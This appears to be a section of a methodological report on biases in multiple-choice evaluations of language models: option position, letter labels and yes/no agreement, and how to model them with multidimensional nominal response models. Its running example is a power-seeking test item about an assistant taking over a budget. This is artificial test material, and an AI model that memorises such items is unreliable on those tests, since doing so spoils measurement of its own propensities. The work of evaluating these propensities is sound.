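Unless the letters are rearranged separately from the answers, A will always mark the first line. Using only the orders A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A keeps A and D on the outer lines and B and C on the inner ones, so a preference for the inner lines looks exactly like a preference for B and C.

Shifting the letters by one line, to B, C, D, A, avoids this problem. Across the two letterings, the first line has A then B, the second B then C, the third C then D, and the fourth D then A. This chain connects every letter to every line, so an analyst can estimate both the letter preferences and the line preferences, provided that the two add together.

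Arbitrary codes can replace letters as labels, but experimenters still need to balance positions. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose between images labelled with two-character codes with no natural order. It picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

Rearranging labels also makes scoring errors more likely. Jeong and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on exam questions fell from 67.6% to 67.1% when they removed the labels, to 64.6% when they shuffled the options, and to 23.8% when they did both. They conclude that the model had depended on the labels and the option order. A scoring fault seems more likely, since each change alone had little effect and 23.8% is roughly what random marking would give. Evaluators should store the printed list of options with every answer and check a sample by hand.

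### Asking the opposite question

To detect a bias towards "yes" or "no", the evaluator has to ask each question in two opposite forms. A four-option item might ask, "Should the assistant take over the budget?" and offer "Yes, take it over now", "Yes, take it over until Friday", "No, ask the manager" and "No, leave it to the team". The opposite form asks, "Should the assistant stay out of the budget?" and swaps "yes" and "no" in all four options. The actions stay the same, so the keyed option begins with "yes" in one form and "no" in the other. To separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, the evaluator would also need Huang's versions with letters as answers.

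Testing with only one wording can be badly misleading. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether using a tool would be wise. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B said yes only 15–20% of the time, which makes them look cautious. But when asked whether using the tool would be unwise or a mistake, they still mostly said no, which amounts to favouring the tool about 75–90% of the time. Rephrasing the question without reversing it would not have revealed this, because at least 15 of the 16 models still looked cautious under five other wordings with the same polarity.

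Reversing a question also has drawbacks, because it changes the question's content. Huang acknowledges that neither changing the verb nor rewriting the whole question gives a perfect logical complement. For example, a model might neither approve of an action nor oppose it.

Reversing a question with a negation is riskier, because models often misread negations. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), six instruction-trained models judged whether images met stated requirements. Their agreement with the reference labels was 7.8 to 18.8 points lower when the questions about negated requirements contained the negation. The answer should always change between the affirmative and negated forms of a question, but it changed 77.5% of the time for Qwen3-VL-32B and 40.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which putting "Is it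 false that" before a question left the probability returned by a version of the Laya decision model almost unchanged. This in effect reversed the model's decision on 98% of items.

A model that overlooks negations can easily be mistaken for one that tends to agree. Either might say yes both to "Should the assistant take over?" and to "Is it false that the assistant should take over?" They differ on proposals that the model rejects, where a model that overlooks the negation says no to both versions and one that tends to agree says yes to both. The test should therefore include proposals that most models would reject as well as ones they would accept.

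Wording that avoids negation altogether, such as "stay out of the budget", is better. Negative questions such as "Do you not agree with what X did?" are particularly poor because both "yes" and "no" are ambiguous answers. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), models began some answers with "yes" and others with "no", whether they went on to endorse or reject the action.

People should judge whether the two wordings in each pair of questions match before any model answers them. Dropping every pair on which models contradict themselves would remove badly matched wordings, but it would also remove the evidence of agreement bias.

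### Counting the calls

One workable plan for a test of 50 four-option items is

50 items × 4 rotations × 2 label mappings × 2 polarities = 800 calls per model

A suite of five such tests takes 4,000 calls per model, or 224,000 for a panel of 56 models. Using all 24 orders instead of four would raise the number of calls for one test from 800 to 4,800 per model. An evaluator who can't run 800 calls per test could give each item half of the combinations and a matching item the other half.

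Any such reduction in testing must keep keying balanced within every test, not just across the whole suite, to avoid the false correlations and trade-offs described in the previous section. Liu and colleagues likewise note that, for judges, equal totals in each position do not guarantee balance within each comparison.

Each call should start a new conversation. Otherwise the prompt includes the model's earlier answers, and the model may continue their pattern, just as some models copied the position of the correct answer from solved examples in their prompts.

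Repeating a call shows how much the answers vary by chance. Without repeats, an evaluator may mistake this variation for order sensitivity, as Ok and colleagues found with recent OpenAI models. For reducing bias, however, it is better to use extra calls on new orders than on repeats. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten repeats of one fixed order. The balanced orders agreed with human ratings detectably better in 8 of 12 comparisons and detectably worse in none.

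Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, combined both methods in a study of models that recommend products to shoppers. Each question offered two matched products, one of which carried a sales message such as "Recommended by audio experts". The researchers varied which product carried the message and whether that product came first, and made six calls for each of the four combinations at each price. This design separated the message's effect from the effects of product and position.

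The evaluator also needs to decide how to score refusals and unreadable answers before the test begins. Counting them as rejections of the keyed option would make a model that refuses everything look free of power-seeking. Recording them as a separate category and comparing their rates across orders, letters and polarities is safer. If a model refuses more often when the keyed option comes first, dropping the refusals leaves fewer answers from that order, and the design is no longer balanced. Buecheler and colleagues treated unreadable replies as missing and dropped one model, Nova Pro, because 21% of its replies were missing.

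Evaluators who read the probabilities of the letters instead of the written answer face the same problem, but it is harder to see. In Khan and colleagues' two models, the four letters together received only 79% and 73% of the probability. Rescaling these figures to 100% hides the probability that the model would have written something else.

### GYROval and the cost of a fixed order

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural values with 224 items, one for every combination of seven themes, four roles (such as advising someone or acting for them) and eight values. Each item offers two legitimate courses of action, so there is no answer key. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour secular over sacred values, or emancipative values over obedience.

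Their paper reviews the evidence on option order and notes that swapping the options improves reliability more than repeating the same prompt. However, the main run used one fixed order. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its sample size and results are missing from the records. A word-based check could identify the option counted as secular or emancipative in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that favours the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is. The second option was also slightly longer on average and contained more hedging, and swapping the order would not correct these differences.

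The main finding was a fairly stable ranking of 20 models across roles, themes, two languages and two temperatures. This does not rule out a position effect, because the printed order never changed and a stable position preference would also produce a stable ranking. Content clearly mattered, since the average score varied by 22 percentage points between roles. The results do not show how much of the difference between models, whose scores ranged from 55% to 84%, came from position.

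Didenko and colleagues could have checked for order effects by asking every item once in each order, which would have taken about 450 calls, compared with roughly 6,750 in the actual run. Most models instead answered each item 30 times at temperature zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so the median model's thousands of answers carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. The researchers plan to rerun some of the models with the options swapped. Their handling of missing answers is a better example to follow. They excluded the 1.8% of English responses that were unusable, then repeated the analysis with each gap filled by the model's most common answer to that item, and the results hardly changed.

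They also argue that the 12 items with the counted option first are not reverse-keyed, because an option's position is not part of its meaning. That is correct for agreement bias, but moving the counted option controls for a position preference in the same way that reverse keying controls for agreement bias. The main weakness of the 12 items is that they are few and differ in content from the other 129.

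### Averaging the answers or modelling them

When a model has answered an item in both orders, the simplest correction is to average the probabilities. This removes the direction of a position preference, but it also understates how strongly the model prefers one option for its content. Suppose a model's content preference for the keyed option is 1 on the log-odds scale, and its pull towards the first option is 2.

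| Keyed option | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Printed first | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Printed second | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 1 | 0.73 |

Without the position pull, the probability would be 0.73. Averaging the probabilities gives too low a figure because the logistic curve flattens near 1, so a pull toward the keyed option raises its probability less than an equal pull away lowers it. Averaging the log-odds cancels the pull exactly. The reversal product described earlier uses the same principle, since multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms.

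Liu and colleagues derived the size of this shrinkage. Let D be how much more often the model picks the first of two equally good options than the second. Near an even choice, averaging multiplies the slope of the log-odds by 1 − D². In the example, D is 0.76, so a small preference shrinks to 42% of its true size. In their data on language-model judges, estimates of how strongly a judge responded to quality shrank almost exactly as predicted. For Llama-4-Scout, the estimate after averaging over both orders was 54% of the estimate from a statistical model with a position term. For the median judge it was 93%, so the problem is serious mainly for strongly biased models.

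This means that two models with the same preference for power can get different scores on a propensity test because one has a stronger position preference. The effect could be common. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. Order alone decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%, and averaging over both orders moved the measured preferences closer to 50%.

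Averaging log-odds is not always possible, because many commercial models return only an answer. If a model picks the keyed option in every call, its estimated log-odds are infinite. The evaluator then has to fit a response model with a position term, which estimates the effect of position from all the items together. The method matters less when the evaluator only needs to know which option a model favours. Khan and colleagues compared three ways of combining results from four orders (averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities and taking a majority vote) and found no clear difference in accuracy.

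An average of 50% is particularly hard to interpret, because a model that always answers A scores exactly 50% in balanced orders, the same as a model that is truly undecided. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that always answering A is how models express indifference when they are forced to choose. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when asked whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, so its answers followed the content once one option was clearly better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that position mattered most when the options were close in value.

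That interpretation does not fit every model. In Buecheler and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B recommended the first product in about 97% of trials. It usually recommended the first of two otherwise identical products even when the first cost 80% more. To tell such a model from an undecided one, an evaluator has to keep the answers from each order separate and include items on which one option is clearly better.

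## Adding position, label and agreement dimensions to the response model

When an evaluator presents each item in several orders, with several sets of letter labels and in two opposite wordings, content and format sometimes favour different options. Averaging the answers cancels some format effects, but it doesn't show how large they are, and it understates the preferences of strongly biased models. A response model with a separate latent variable for each format effect can estimate the preference and the biases together.

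Bock's nominal formula has only one latent variable. The multidimensional nominal response model has as many as the analyst needs. For a respondent with levels θ_1 to θ_D on D dimensions, the probability of choosing option k is

P(k) = exp(Σ_d a_d s_kd θ_d + c_k) / Σ_m exp(Σ_d a_d s_md θ_d + c_m)

The sums run over dimensions d and options m. The intercept c_k works as in Bock's formula, and the item has one slope a_d for each dimension. This formula adds the scoring value s_kd, which sets how much a high level on dimension d favours option k. An item's scoring function for a dimension is the list of its scoring values on that dimension, one for each option.

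### How the formula developed

*Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* credits Takane and de Leeuw with extending Bock's formula to several latent variables. Henninger (2019), in *Psychometric modeling as a tool to investigate heterogeneous response scale use*, describes how psychologists then adapted it to response styles. Bolt and Johnson (2009) added a style dimension alongside the trait and estimated its scoring values from the data. If the estimates were positive for the two ends of a rating scale and negative in between, the dimension represented extreme responding. Estimating the scoring values required them to assume that the trait and the style were uncorrelated.

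Bolt and Newton (2011) instead fixed the scores in advance, for example at 1 for the two ends of the scale and 0 for the options between them. They also measured a single style using several questionnaires at once. With fixed scores, an analyst can estimate the correlation between trait and style.

Falk and Cai (2016), in *A flexible full-information approach to the modeling of response styles*, separated the slope from the scoring function. Two items can then share a definition of extreme responding but differ in how strongly they elicit it. Their model also allows the scoring function to differ between items. A test of language models needs this second feature, because a preference for the letter A favours a different option whenever the letters are reassigned.

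### Scoring functions on a rating scale

The tutorial *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model* fits the formula to the answers of 586 people to 35 questions about their quality of life. Each question has seven categories, numbered 0 to 6. For one of its items, the tutorial gives a slope of 0.46 on quality of life and 1.03 on extreme responding, with these scores and intercepts:

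| Category | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-of-life score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Extreme-responding score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intercept | 0.00 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 2.56 | 2.89 | 2.96 | 2.72 |

The log-odds of choosing one category over another depend on the differences between their scores. Write Q for a person's quality of life and E for their level of extreme responding. The log-odds of category 1 over category 0 are

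1.16 + 0.46 Q − 1.03 E

A high E lowers the odds of category 1 over category 0 because category 0 is an end of the scale. For category 2 over category 1, the log-odds are 0.01 + 0.46 Q. E drops out because neither category is an end.

The published parameters also give the probabilities for whole answers:

| Respondent | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|
| Average on both dimensions (Q = 0, E = 0) | 1.4% | 21% |
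| Higher quality of life (Q = 1, E = 0) | 0.2% | 39% |
| More extreme responding (Q = 0, E = 1) | 2.7% | 42% |

A single answer in the highest category is therefore little help in telling whether a person has a good life or tends to choose the ends of scales. We can distinguish the two over many items, because an extreme responder also uses the lowest category more often.

The slopes of 1.03 on extreme responding (E) and 0.46 on quality of life (Q) can't be compared directly to tell which one this item measures better, because the size of a slope depends on how the analyst codes the scores. The quality-of-life score changes by six points between category 0 and category 6, so it contributes 6 × 0.46 = 2.76 per unit of Q. If the end categories scored 1 and the others −1, the slope on E would halve to 0.515 and every probability would stay the same.

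The tutorial warns against redundant scoring functions. A third dimension that scored the five middle categories 1 and the two end categories 0 would be the extreme-responding dimension with its sign reversed, so the data could not separate the two. On a four-point scale, an agreement dimension scored 0, 0, 1, 1 is uncomfortably close to a trait scored 0, 1, 2, 3.

It also shows why counting is a poor substitute for fitting the formula. The simplest measure of extreme responding is how often a person chooses an end of the scale. In the quality-of-life data, this count was high for people with very good or very bad total scores and low for those in between, as expected if content affected it. Estimates from the full pattern of answers showed no clear relationship, and the estimated correlation between the two dimensions was only −0.15. Counting how often a language model answers A has the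 same weakness when the keyed option is usually A.

### Scores that move with the presentation

On a rating scale, "strongly agree" is always at the end, so one scoring function per dimension is enough. In a choice item for language models, an option keeps the same content score in every presentation, but its format scores depend on its position, its letter and whether choosing it means saying yes. The table shows two presentations of the four-option budget item from the previous section. The second reverses the question, moves each option down a line (the last goes to the top) and shifts the letters. An option scores +1 for affirmation if it begins with "yes" and −1 if it begins with "no".

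| Option | Content score | First presentation | Second presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it over now | 2 | line 1, A, +1 | line 2, C, −1 |
| Take it over until Friday | 1 | line 2, B, +1 | line 3, D, −1 |
| Ask the manager | 0 | line 3, C, −1 | line 4, A, +1 |
| Leave it to the team | 0 | line 4, D, −1 | line 1, B, +1 |

In the first presentation, line and letter coincide, and the affirmation scores almost repeat the content scores. The second presentation separates line from letter and affirmation from content. The content scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 are the evaluator's judgement of how much power each action takes. An evaluator who doubts them can estimate a separate content slope for each option, as Bock did.

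The formula below is a construction from the psychometric models, adapted to language models by letting the format scores change with each presentation. Fei and colleagues have fitted a related formula with position preferences, which the next section covers. For an item with K options,

P(k) = exp(U_k) / Σ_m exp(U_m), with m running from 1 to K

U_k = a s_k θ + c_k + Σ_p x_kp φ_p + Σ_l y_kl λ_l + z_k ω

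The Greek letters describe the language model. θ is its propensity, φ_p its preference for line p, λ_l its preference for label l, and ω its tendency to affirm. The item determines the slope a, the content scores s_k and the intercepts c_k. The presentation determines x_kp, which is 1 if option k appears on line p and 0 otherwise; y_kl, which is 1 if option k carries label l and 0 otherwise; and z_k, which is option k's affirmation score. The format slopes are all 1 here.

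The φ and λ values need a constraint, as the intercepts in Bock's formula do. The analyst can make each set sum to zero within each model. If some presentations ask for "yes" or "no" and others use letters for the two verdicts, ω can be split into a bias towards the word and a bias towards the verdict.

With two options, only the difference between the two exponents matters. The log-odds of choosing the keyed option are

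L = (aθ + c) + xφ + yλ + zω

Here φ is how much more the model favours the first line than the second, λ is how much more it favours A than B, and ω is how much more it favours affirming than denying. The signs x, y and z are +1 when the keyed option is first, is labelled A or is the affirmative answer, respectively, and −1 otherwise. The slope a now includes the difference between the two content scores, and c is the difference between the intercepts.

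Software can treat each presentation as a separate item with its own scoring functions, much as the faking study gives each questionnaire item its own scoring matrix. The analyst must then hold the content slope and intercepts equal across presentations of the same item. Otherwise an option could have a higher intercept whenever it came first, and the intercepts would absorb part of the position effect.

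Because of this constraint, the analyst needs to estimate the average position, label and agreement effects as well as how much models vary around those averages. Analysts usually fix the mean of every latent variable at zero and let the intercepts represent whatever all respondents have in common. Here the intercepts can't represent a shared preference for the first line, because the options keep changing lines.

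### One item in four layouts

Suppose a two-option item has a content term, aθ + c, of 0.4 for some language model, which also has a first-position pull of 1.2 and a label-A pull of 0.6. The agreement term is left out for now. Crossing the two positions with the two labels gives four layouts:

| Keyed option | Log-odds | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First, labelled A | 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 90% |
| First, labelled B | 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 73% |
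| Second, labelled A | 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Second, labelled B | 0.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −1.4 | 20% |

The content alone would produce a rate of 60%. An evaluator would report a strong preference for power after using only the first layout, but a strong aversion to it after using only the last.

The three terms can be recovered from the four log-odds by adding and subtracting. For each term, a layout counts as positive if the effect favours the keyed option there and negative if it works against it:

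content = (2.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 − 1.4) / 4 = 0.4

position = (2.2 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.4) / 4 = 1.2

label = (2.2 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.6

With four log-odds and three unknowns, one comparison is left over. Adding the first and last log-odds, subtracting the middle two and dividing by 4 gives (2.2 − 1.0 + 0.2 − 1.4) / 4 = 0. A result clearly different from zero would mean that the position and label effects don't simply add, for example because the language model favors the label A only when it comes first.

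Most tests use only the first and last layouts, since A normally labels the first line. Their average still gives the correct content term of 0.4. Half their difference is 1.8, which combines the position and label pulls, and these two layouts can't separate them. An evaluator can remove the bias without separating the two pulls, but needs to separate them to predict what happens when another test replaces the letters with bullet points.

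Suppose that choosing the keyed option meant saying "yes" in all four layouts and that the model has a bias of 0.5 towards "yes". The apparent content term of 0.4 is then the sum of a true content term of −0.1 and the 0.5 bias. With the question reversed, the four log-odds become 1.2, 0.0, −1.2 and −2.4, which average −0.6. The average over all eight presentations is −0.1, so the model leans very slightly against taking power.

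These calculations don't work when a model chooses the keyed option every time in one layout, so in practice the analyst fits the formula to many items at once, using the same φ and λ for all of a model's answers.

### Choosing the position dimensions

With two options, there is only one position dimension, first against second. With four, the analyst can use either a single dimension from the top of the list to the bottom or a separate bias for each position.

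A single top-to-bottom dimension might score the four lines 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. This works for models that favour the beginning or end of a list, but not all models do. Jeong and colleagues found that several older models, including ChatGPT and Llama versions, chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a marked bias towards the third. If a model's only preference is a pull of 1 towards the third line, the best fit on this dimension is −0.1, so the analysis would show almost no position preference even though the model has a substantial one.

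Separate preferences avoid this error but require three latent variables instead of one, since the sum-to-zero rule determines the fourth. Henninger describes a precedent in rating-scale research, where Bolt, Lu and Kim (2014) gave each respondent a separate preference for every category under the same rule. Bolt and Johnson's method is a compromise that uses a single dimension and derives its scores from the data. It can show that models differ mainly in how much they favor the middle lines, but it will still misrepresent a model whose preferences follow a different pattern.

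Rating scales raise a similar question, because people's tendencies to choose the ends and to choose the midpoint could be opposite poles of one dimension or two separate dimensions. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* uses simulated answers to compare the two, with the multidimensional nominal formula for both so that a change of formula doesn't affect the comparison. Evaluators of language models can do the same by fitting one position dimension and then three, keeping everything else unchanged. It is safer to start with a separate preference for each line, since the top-to-bottom dimension is a special case of that model.

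### Common or item-specific slopes

The formula above gives every item the same format slopes, so a model's pull towards the first line is equally strong on the log-odds scale throughout the test. Order can still change more answers on some items than on others. With a position pull of 1.2 and a content term of 0, moving the keyed option from first to second changes its probability from 77% to 23%. With a content term of 4, the change is from 99% to 94%. A common slope therefore predicts that flips will be concentrated on close calls, as Ok and colleagues found. A difference in flip rates between items isn't by itself a reason to add item-specific slopes.

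A change in the direction of the bias is a better reason to doubt that a constant position term is enough. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports two studies in which the decision model Jev chose between pairs of options in both orders. The flip rates were almost the same, 8.8% and 8.5%, but the model favoured the second-listed statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study and had an average bias close to zero (0.003) in the second. TypeSafe had reported a bias towards the first option. A constant bias with a common slope can't easily explain these results. Items may differ in their slopes, or the model may have a different position preference for each kind of question.

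Henninger compared common and item-specific slopes on a 60-item personality questionnaire with 11,724 respondents, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC balances fit against the number of parameters, and lower values are better. In models with response styles, item-specific slopes lowered the BIC from 1,708,250 to 1,695,248, but the slopes varied by item for the personality traits as well as the styles. In models without response styles, item-specific trait slopes lowered the BIC by a similar amount, from 1,763,381 to 1,749,091. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the trait slopes.

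Item-specific slopes also add many parameters. A suite of 250 two-option items with position, label and agreement dimensions would need up to 750 format slopes. Henninger and Meiser tried a simpler version that predicts an item's style slopes from its features, such as its complexity or whether it contains a negation. These features explained some, but not all, of the variation in the slopes. For language models, one slope for each type of question or length of option would be a reasonable compromise between a single common slope and 750 separate ones.

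### Whether a bias may correlate with the trait

The analyst must also decide whether to let the format dimensions correlate with the propensity. Wetzel and Carstensen (2017), in *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, found that people's tendency to choose the ends or midpoint of a scale was mostly unrelated to their personality, but their tendencies to agree and to disagree were strongly related to several traits.

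Correlations are plausible in a panel of language models too. If one developer's models avoid taking power and also lean towards "no", the two dimensions will correlate across the panel even though neither causes the other. Forcing the correlation to zero would then misdescribe the panel, and could also distort the estimated propensity of a model that has given few answers.

Henninger and Meiser tested the effect of such assumptions by simulating 5,000 sets of answers, each from 500 people with an extreme-responding style. The differences between the response models were small. Even the model that left out the style estimated the traits well, with a correlation of at least .95 between true and estimated levels. In Falk and Cai's simulations, by contrast, leaving out the style dimensions made the trait estimates worse.

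Henninger and Meiser's result gives little reassurance about choice tests. Ten of the 25 items for each trait in their study were reverse-keyed, and a tendency to choose either end of a scale doesn't consistently favour one pole of the trait. In a choice test where the keyed option is usually A, however, a tendency to choose A consistently favours the keyed pole.

It is therefore better to estimate the correlations than to fix them at zero, provided that the scores are fixed and the presentations are balanced. Even then, a high estimated correlation may reflect a real association across the panel or a design that has not fully separated the bias from the trait.

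### One bias for all tests or one for each format

A suite of tests could use one position dimension for all the tests or a separate one for each. A shared dimension gives the analyst more answers with which to estimate each model's bias. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models*, found that analysing more than one questionnaire at a time could improve the measurement of people's response styles. Wetzel and Carstensen warn that when the same items from a single questionnaire measured both the trait and extreme responding, the style dimension reflected only how people used that scale, not a general tendency.

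There is more reason to doubt that one dimension is enough for language models, because Meyer and colleagues and Huang found that the models' biases can change with the type of test and the answer format. A sensible approach is to use one set of bias dimensions for each answer format, such as letters, numerals and yes/no, and estimate the correlations between formats. Tests that use the same format then share a set of dimensions. If the correlations turn out to be close to 1, the analyst can merge the sets.

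The response model needs separate bias dimensions for each test only if a language model's bias changes with the subject, as Jev's may. Separate dimensions make it harder to tell whether a bias is shared across tests, because they spread the evidence over many correlations, each estimated from fewer answers.

### Where a shared factor enters

So far, θ has stood for the propensity that one test measures. With several tests, each model i has a propensity level on each test t, and a shared factor can contribute to all of them:

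θ_it = b_t G_i + T_it

G_i is the model's level on the shared factor, b_t is how strongly test t depends on it, and T_it is the part of the propensity specific to that test. If G has a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, the covariance between the propensities on two tests is the product of their b values. A test with a b close to zero depends little on the shared factor.

Both G and T enter the formula through θ, so the content scores multiply them and their effects follow an action wherever it appears on the page. The format dimensions can also affect every test, but their effects follow the line, the letter or the word "yes". Only this difference in scoring distinguishes a goal shared by five tests from a letter bias shared by five tests. If the keyed option is always A, the two have identical scores, and a dimension labeled G could reflect either one.

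A more flexible version, which psychologists call a bifactor model, gives every item its own slope on the shared factor and another on the test-specific factor. Earlier researchers had used this model for quality of life, with one general factor and several narrower ones. The tutorial compared it with a simpler model that has one dimension for quality of life, one for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale and one for a tendency to choose the midpoint. The model with the two response styles fitted better, even after a penalty for extra parameters. Some answers that seemed to require additional content factors may therefore have reflected how people used the scale. This is a reason to add the format dimensions before deciding how many propensities a suite of tests measures.

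### Other models of response style

Psychologists have several alternatives to the multidimensional nominal model, most of them designed for rating scales. These models make different assumptions about how a response style affects an answer.

| Approach | What it assumes | Rating scales | Unordered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional nominal | Trait and style add up in a single choice | Suitable | Suitable |
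| Decision tree | Trait and style act in separate steps | Suitable | Only if the options form natural groups |
| Person-specific thresholds | Style moves the boundaries between neighbouring categories | Suitable | Unsuitable, as there are no boundaries |
| Random intercept | Each respondent has one constant shift | Suitable for acquiescence | Suitable with two options |

*What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (Tutz, 2019) defines a response model as nominal if the same formula still holds after any reordering of the categories. Options such as "ask the manager" and "leave it to the team" have no natural order, so a formula for them should meet this criterion. Bock's formula meets it as long as the slopes are estimated freely from the data, but it becomes a model for ordered categories if the analyst requires the slopes to rise from one category to the next.

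A decision tree breaks an answer into a series of yes/no steps. In Zhang and Wang's example for a five-point scale, the respondent first chooses the midpoint or moves on, then agrees or disagrees, and finally decides whether to choose the extreme. The trait affects only the second step, and the styles affect the other two. Tutz points out that in such a tree the choice between "strongly disagree" and "weakly disagree" doesn't depend on the trait. In the nominal formula, by contrast, a strong trait can make up for a weak style, or a strong style for a weak trait, as the quality-of-life item showed.

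Trees are harder to apply to position bias. On a rating scale, each category shows which path the respondent took, but when a language model answers A, the answer doesn't show whether the model weighed the options or just picked a letter. A tree could still be useful for refusals, where the first step is whether the model answers or refuses and the second is which option it chooses.

A response model can give each person their own thresholds, the trait levels at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely. *Response Styles in the Partial Credit Model* (Tutz, Schauberger and Berger, 2018) gives each respondent a number γ that shifts the thresholds. On a five-point scale, it moves the lower two down by 1.5γ and 0.5γ and the upper two up by 0.5γ and 1.5γ. A positive γ therefore widens the middle categories, and a negative γ makes the end categories more likely. Jin and Wang (2014) instead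 multiplied all the thresholds by a personal factor, which Tutz and colleagues describe as much harder to estimate.

Henninger and Meiser show that many threshold models and style-dimension models are the same models in different notation. A respondent's shift at a boundary is the difference between their preferences for the categories on either side. For example, scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 for extreme responding move the outer two boundaries in opposite directions and leave the inner two unchanged. The threshold notation is convenient for ratings, but it doesn't naturally apply to a choice among four different actions.

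The random intercept is the simplest alternative. It adds one constant per respondent to every item, regardless of content. Plieninger and Heck note that this approach, which they trace to Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman (2006) among others, makes agreeing and disagreeing opposite ends of a single dimension. Meyer and colleagues' formula for separating trait from bias has the same structure. Didenko and colleagues likewise describe a preference for a fixed answer slot as a constant offset for each model.

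For two-option items with one format effect, the random intercept and the nominal formula are equivalent. The log-odds of answering A are λ plus the content term when A is the keyed option, and λ minus the content term when B is, so the bias λ is a constant. This holds only if the analyst records whether the model answered A. If the analyst records whether it chose the keyed option instead, a constant shift can't be distinguished from a higher propensity. With four options, one constant per model can't describe preferences for four lines, and the analyst needs the fuller formula.

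The best direct comparison of these approaches comes from people answering rating scales. Zhang and Wang fitted a nominal model, a decision tree and a mixture model to nine items on academic self-confidence from 7,570 German students. The mixture model sorts respondents into groups with different response styles. They checked the results against the students' grades and their use of the scale on 60 unrelated items. Without a correction for response styles, self-confidence correlated at 0.17 with extreme responding on the unrelated items. All three methods brought this correlation close to zero and hardly changed the correlation between self-confidence and grades.

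The methods differed more in how well they measured the styles themselves. The nominal model and the tree did about equally well on extreme responding, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64. For midpoint responding, the correlation was 0.58 for the nominal model and 0.39 for the tree, rising to 0.48 after Zhang and Wang redefined the tree's steps. These results modestly favour the nominal model, but they are weak evidence about lists of unordered options or about language models.

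Plieninger and Heck's model offers an alternative to adding trait and style together. As Henninger explains, it assumes that each "agree" answer comes from either acquiescence or real agreement, not a blend of the two. A language model that worked this way might ignore the content on 20% of calls and answer A, so it would choose A at least 20% of the time even when the content strongly favoured B. Under the additive formula, a model with a pull of 1.2 towards A and a content preference of 4 for B would choose A only 6% of the time.

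Items with one clearly better option can therefore distinguish the two accounts. Ok and colleagues found that flips are concentrated on close calls, which supports the additive formula for most of the models they tested. Llama-3.1-8B, which kept recommending the first product despite its higher price, could have either a very strong additive pull or a fixed habit that ignores content. An evaluator would have to keep raising the first product's price to tell which. The model should eventually stop recommending it if the pull is additive, but not if the choice is a fixed habit.

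## Fitting the model to a population of language models

A response model with position, label and agreement dimensions is useful only if an analyst can estimate it from the answers of the available language models, which may number a few dozen. Fei and colleagues have come closest to showing how to do this. Their LLM Nominal Response Model extends Bock's formula with a set of position preferences for each language model, and they fitted it to 189 models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. The items test knowledge and reasoning, so the trait is an ability rather than a propensity.

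### The LLM Nominal Response Model

The data are probabilities rather than chosen answers. For every model and item, Fei and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning and recorded the probability the model gave to each option's letter as the first token (word or word fragment) of its answer. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

For model i, item j and the option printed in position k, the main utility is

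u_ijk = h_i (a_jk θ_i + c_jk + φ_ik)

Here θ_i is the model's ability, a_jk and c_jk are the option's slope and intercept from Bock's formula, and φ_ik is the model's preference for position k. The new parameter h_i is the model's sharpness. Two models can rank the options identically while one gives its favourite a probability of 95% and the other only 60%. Without h_i, the fit might attribute that difference in confidence to ability.

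The second part of the formula describes what a model does when an item is too hard for it. Each model has a set of fallback preferences ρ_ik, one for each position, and a gate G_ij between 0 and 1 that decides how much weight they get:

G_ij = σ(w − κ(θ_i − b_j))

P(k) = exp((1 − G_ij) u_ijk + G_ij ρ_ik) / Σ_m exp((1 − G_ij) u_ijm + G_ij ρ_im)

The constants w and κ are the same for all models and items. Fei and colleagues calculate the difficulty b_j from the item's slopes and intercepts, so it is not a separate parameter. It is a linear approximation to the ability at which the right answer becomes as likely as all the wrong ones together.

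Suppose the content of a two-option item favours the right answer by 2 on the log-odds scale, and the model's fallback habit favours the wrong answer's position by 1. With a gate of 0.1, the log-odds of the right answer are 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, so the model chooses it with probability 85%. If the item is much harder for the model and the gate is 0.8, the log-odds are 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and the probability falls to 40%.

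Several constraints fix the scale. As described earlier, each item's slopes and intercepts sum to zero, and so do each model's position and fallback preferences. Sharpness must be positive, κ can't be negative, and ability has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fit minimises

Loss = −Σ_ijk q_ijk log P_ijk + ½ Σ_i θ_i²

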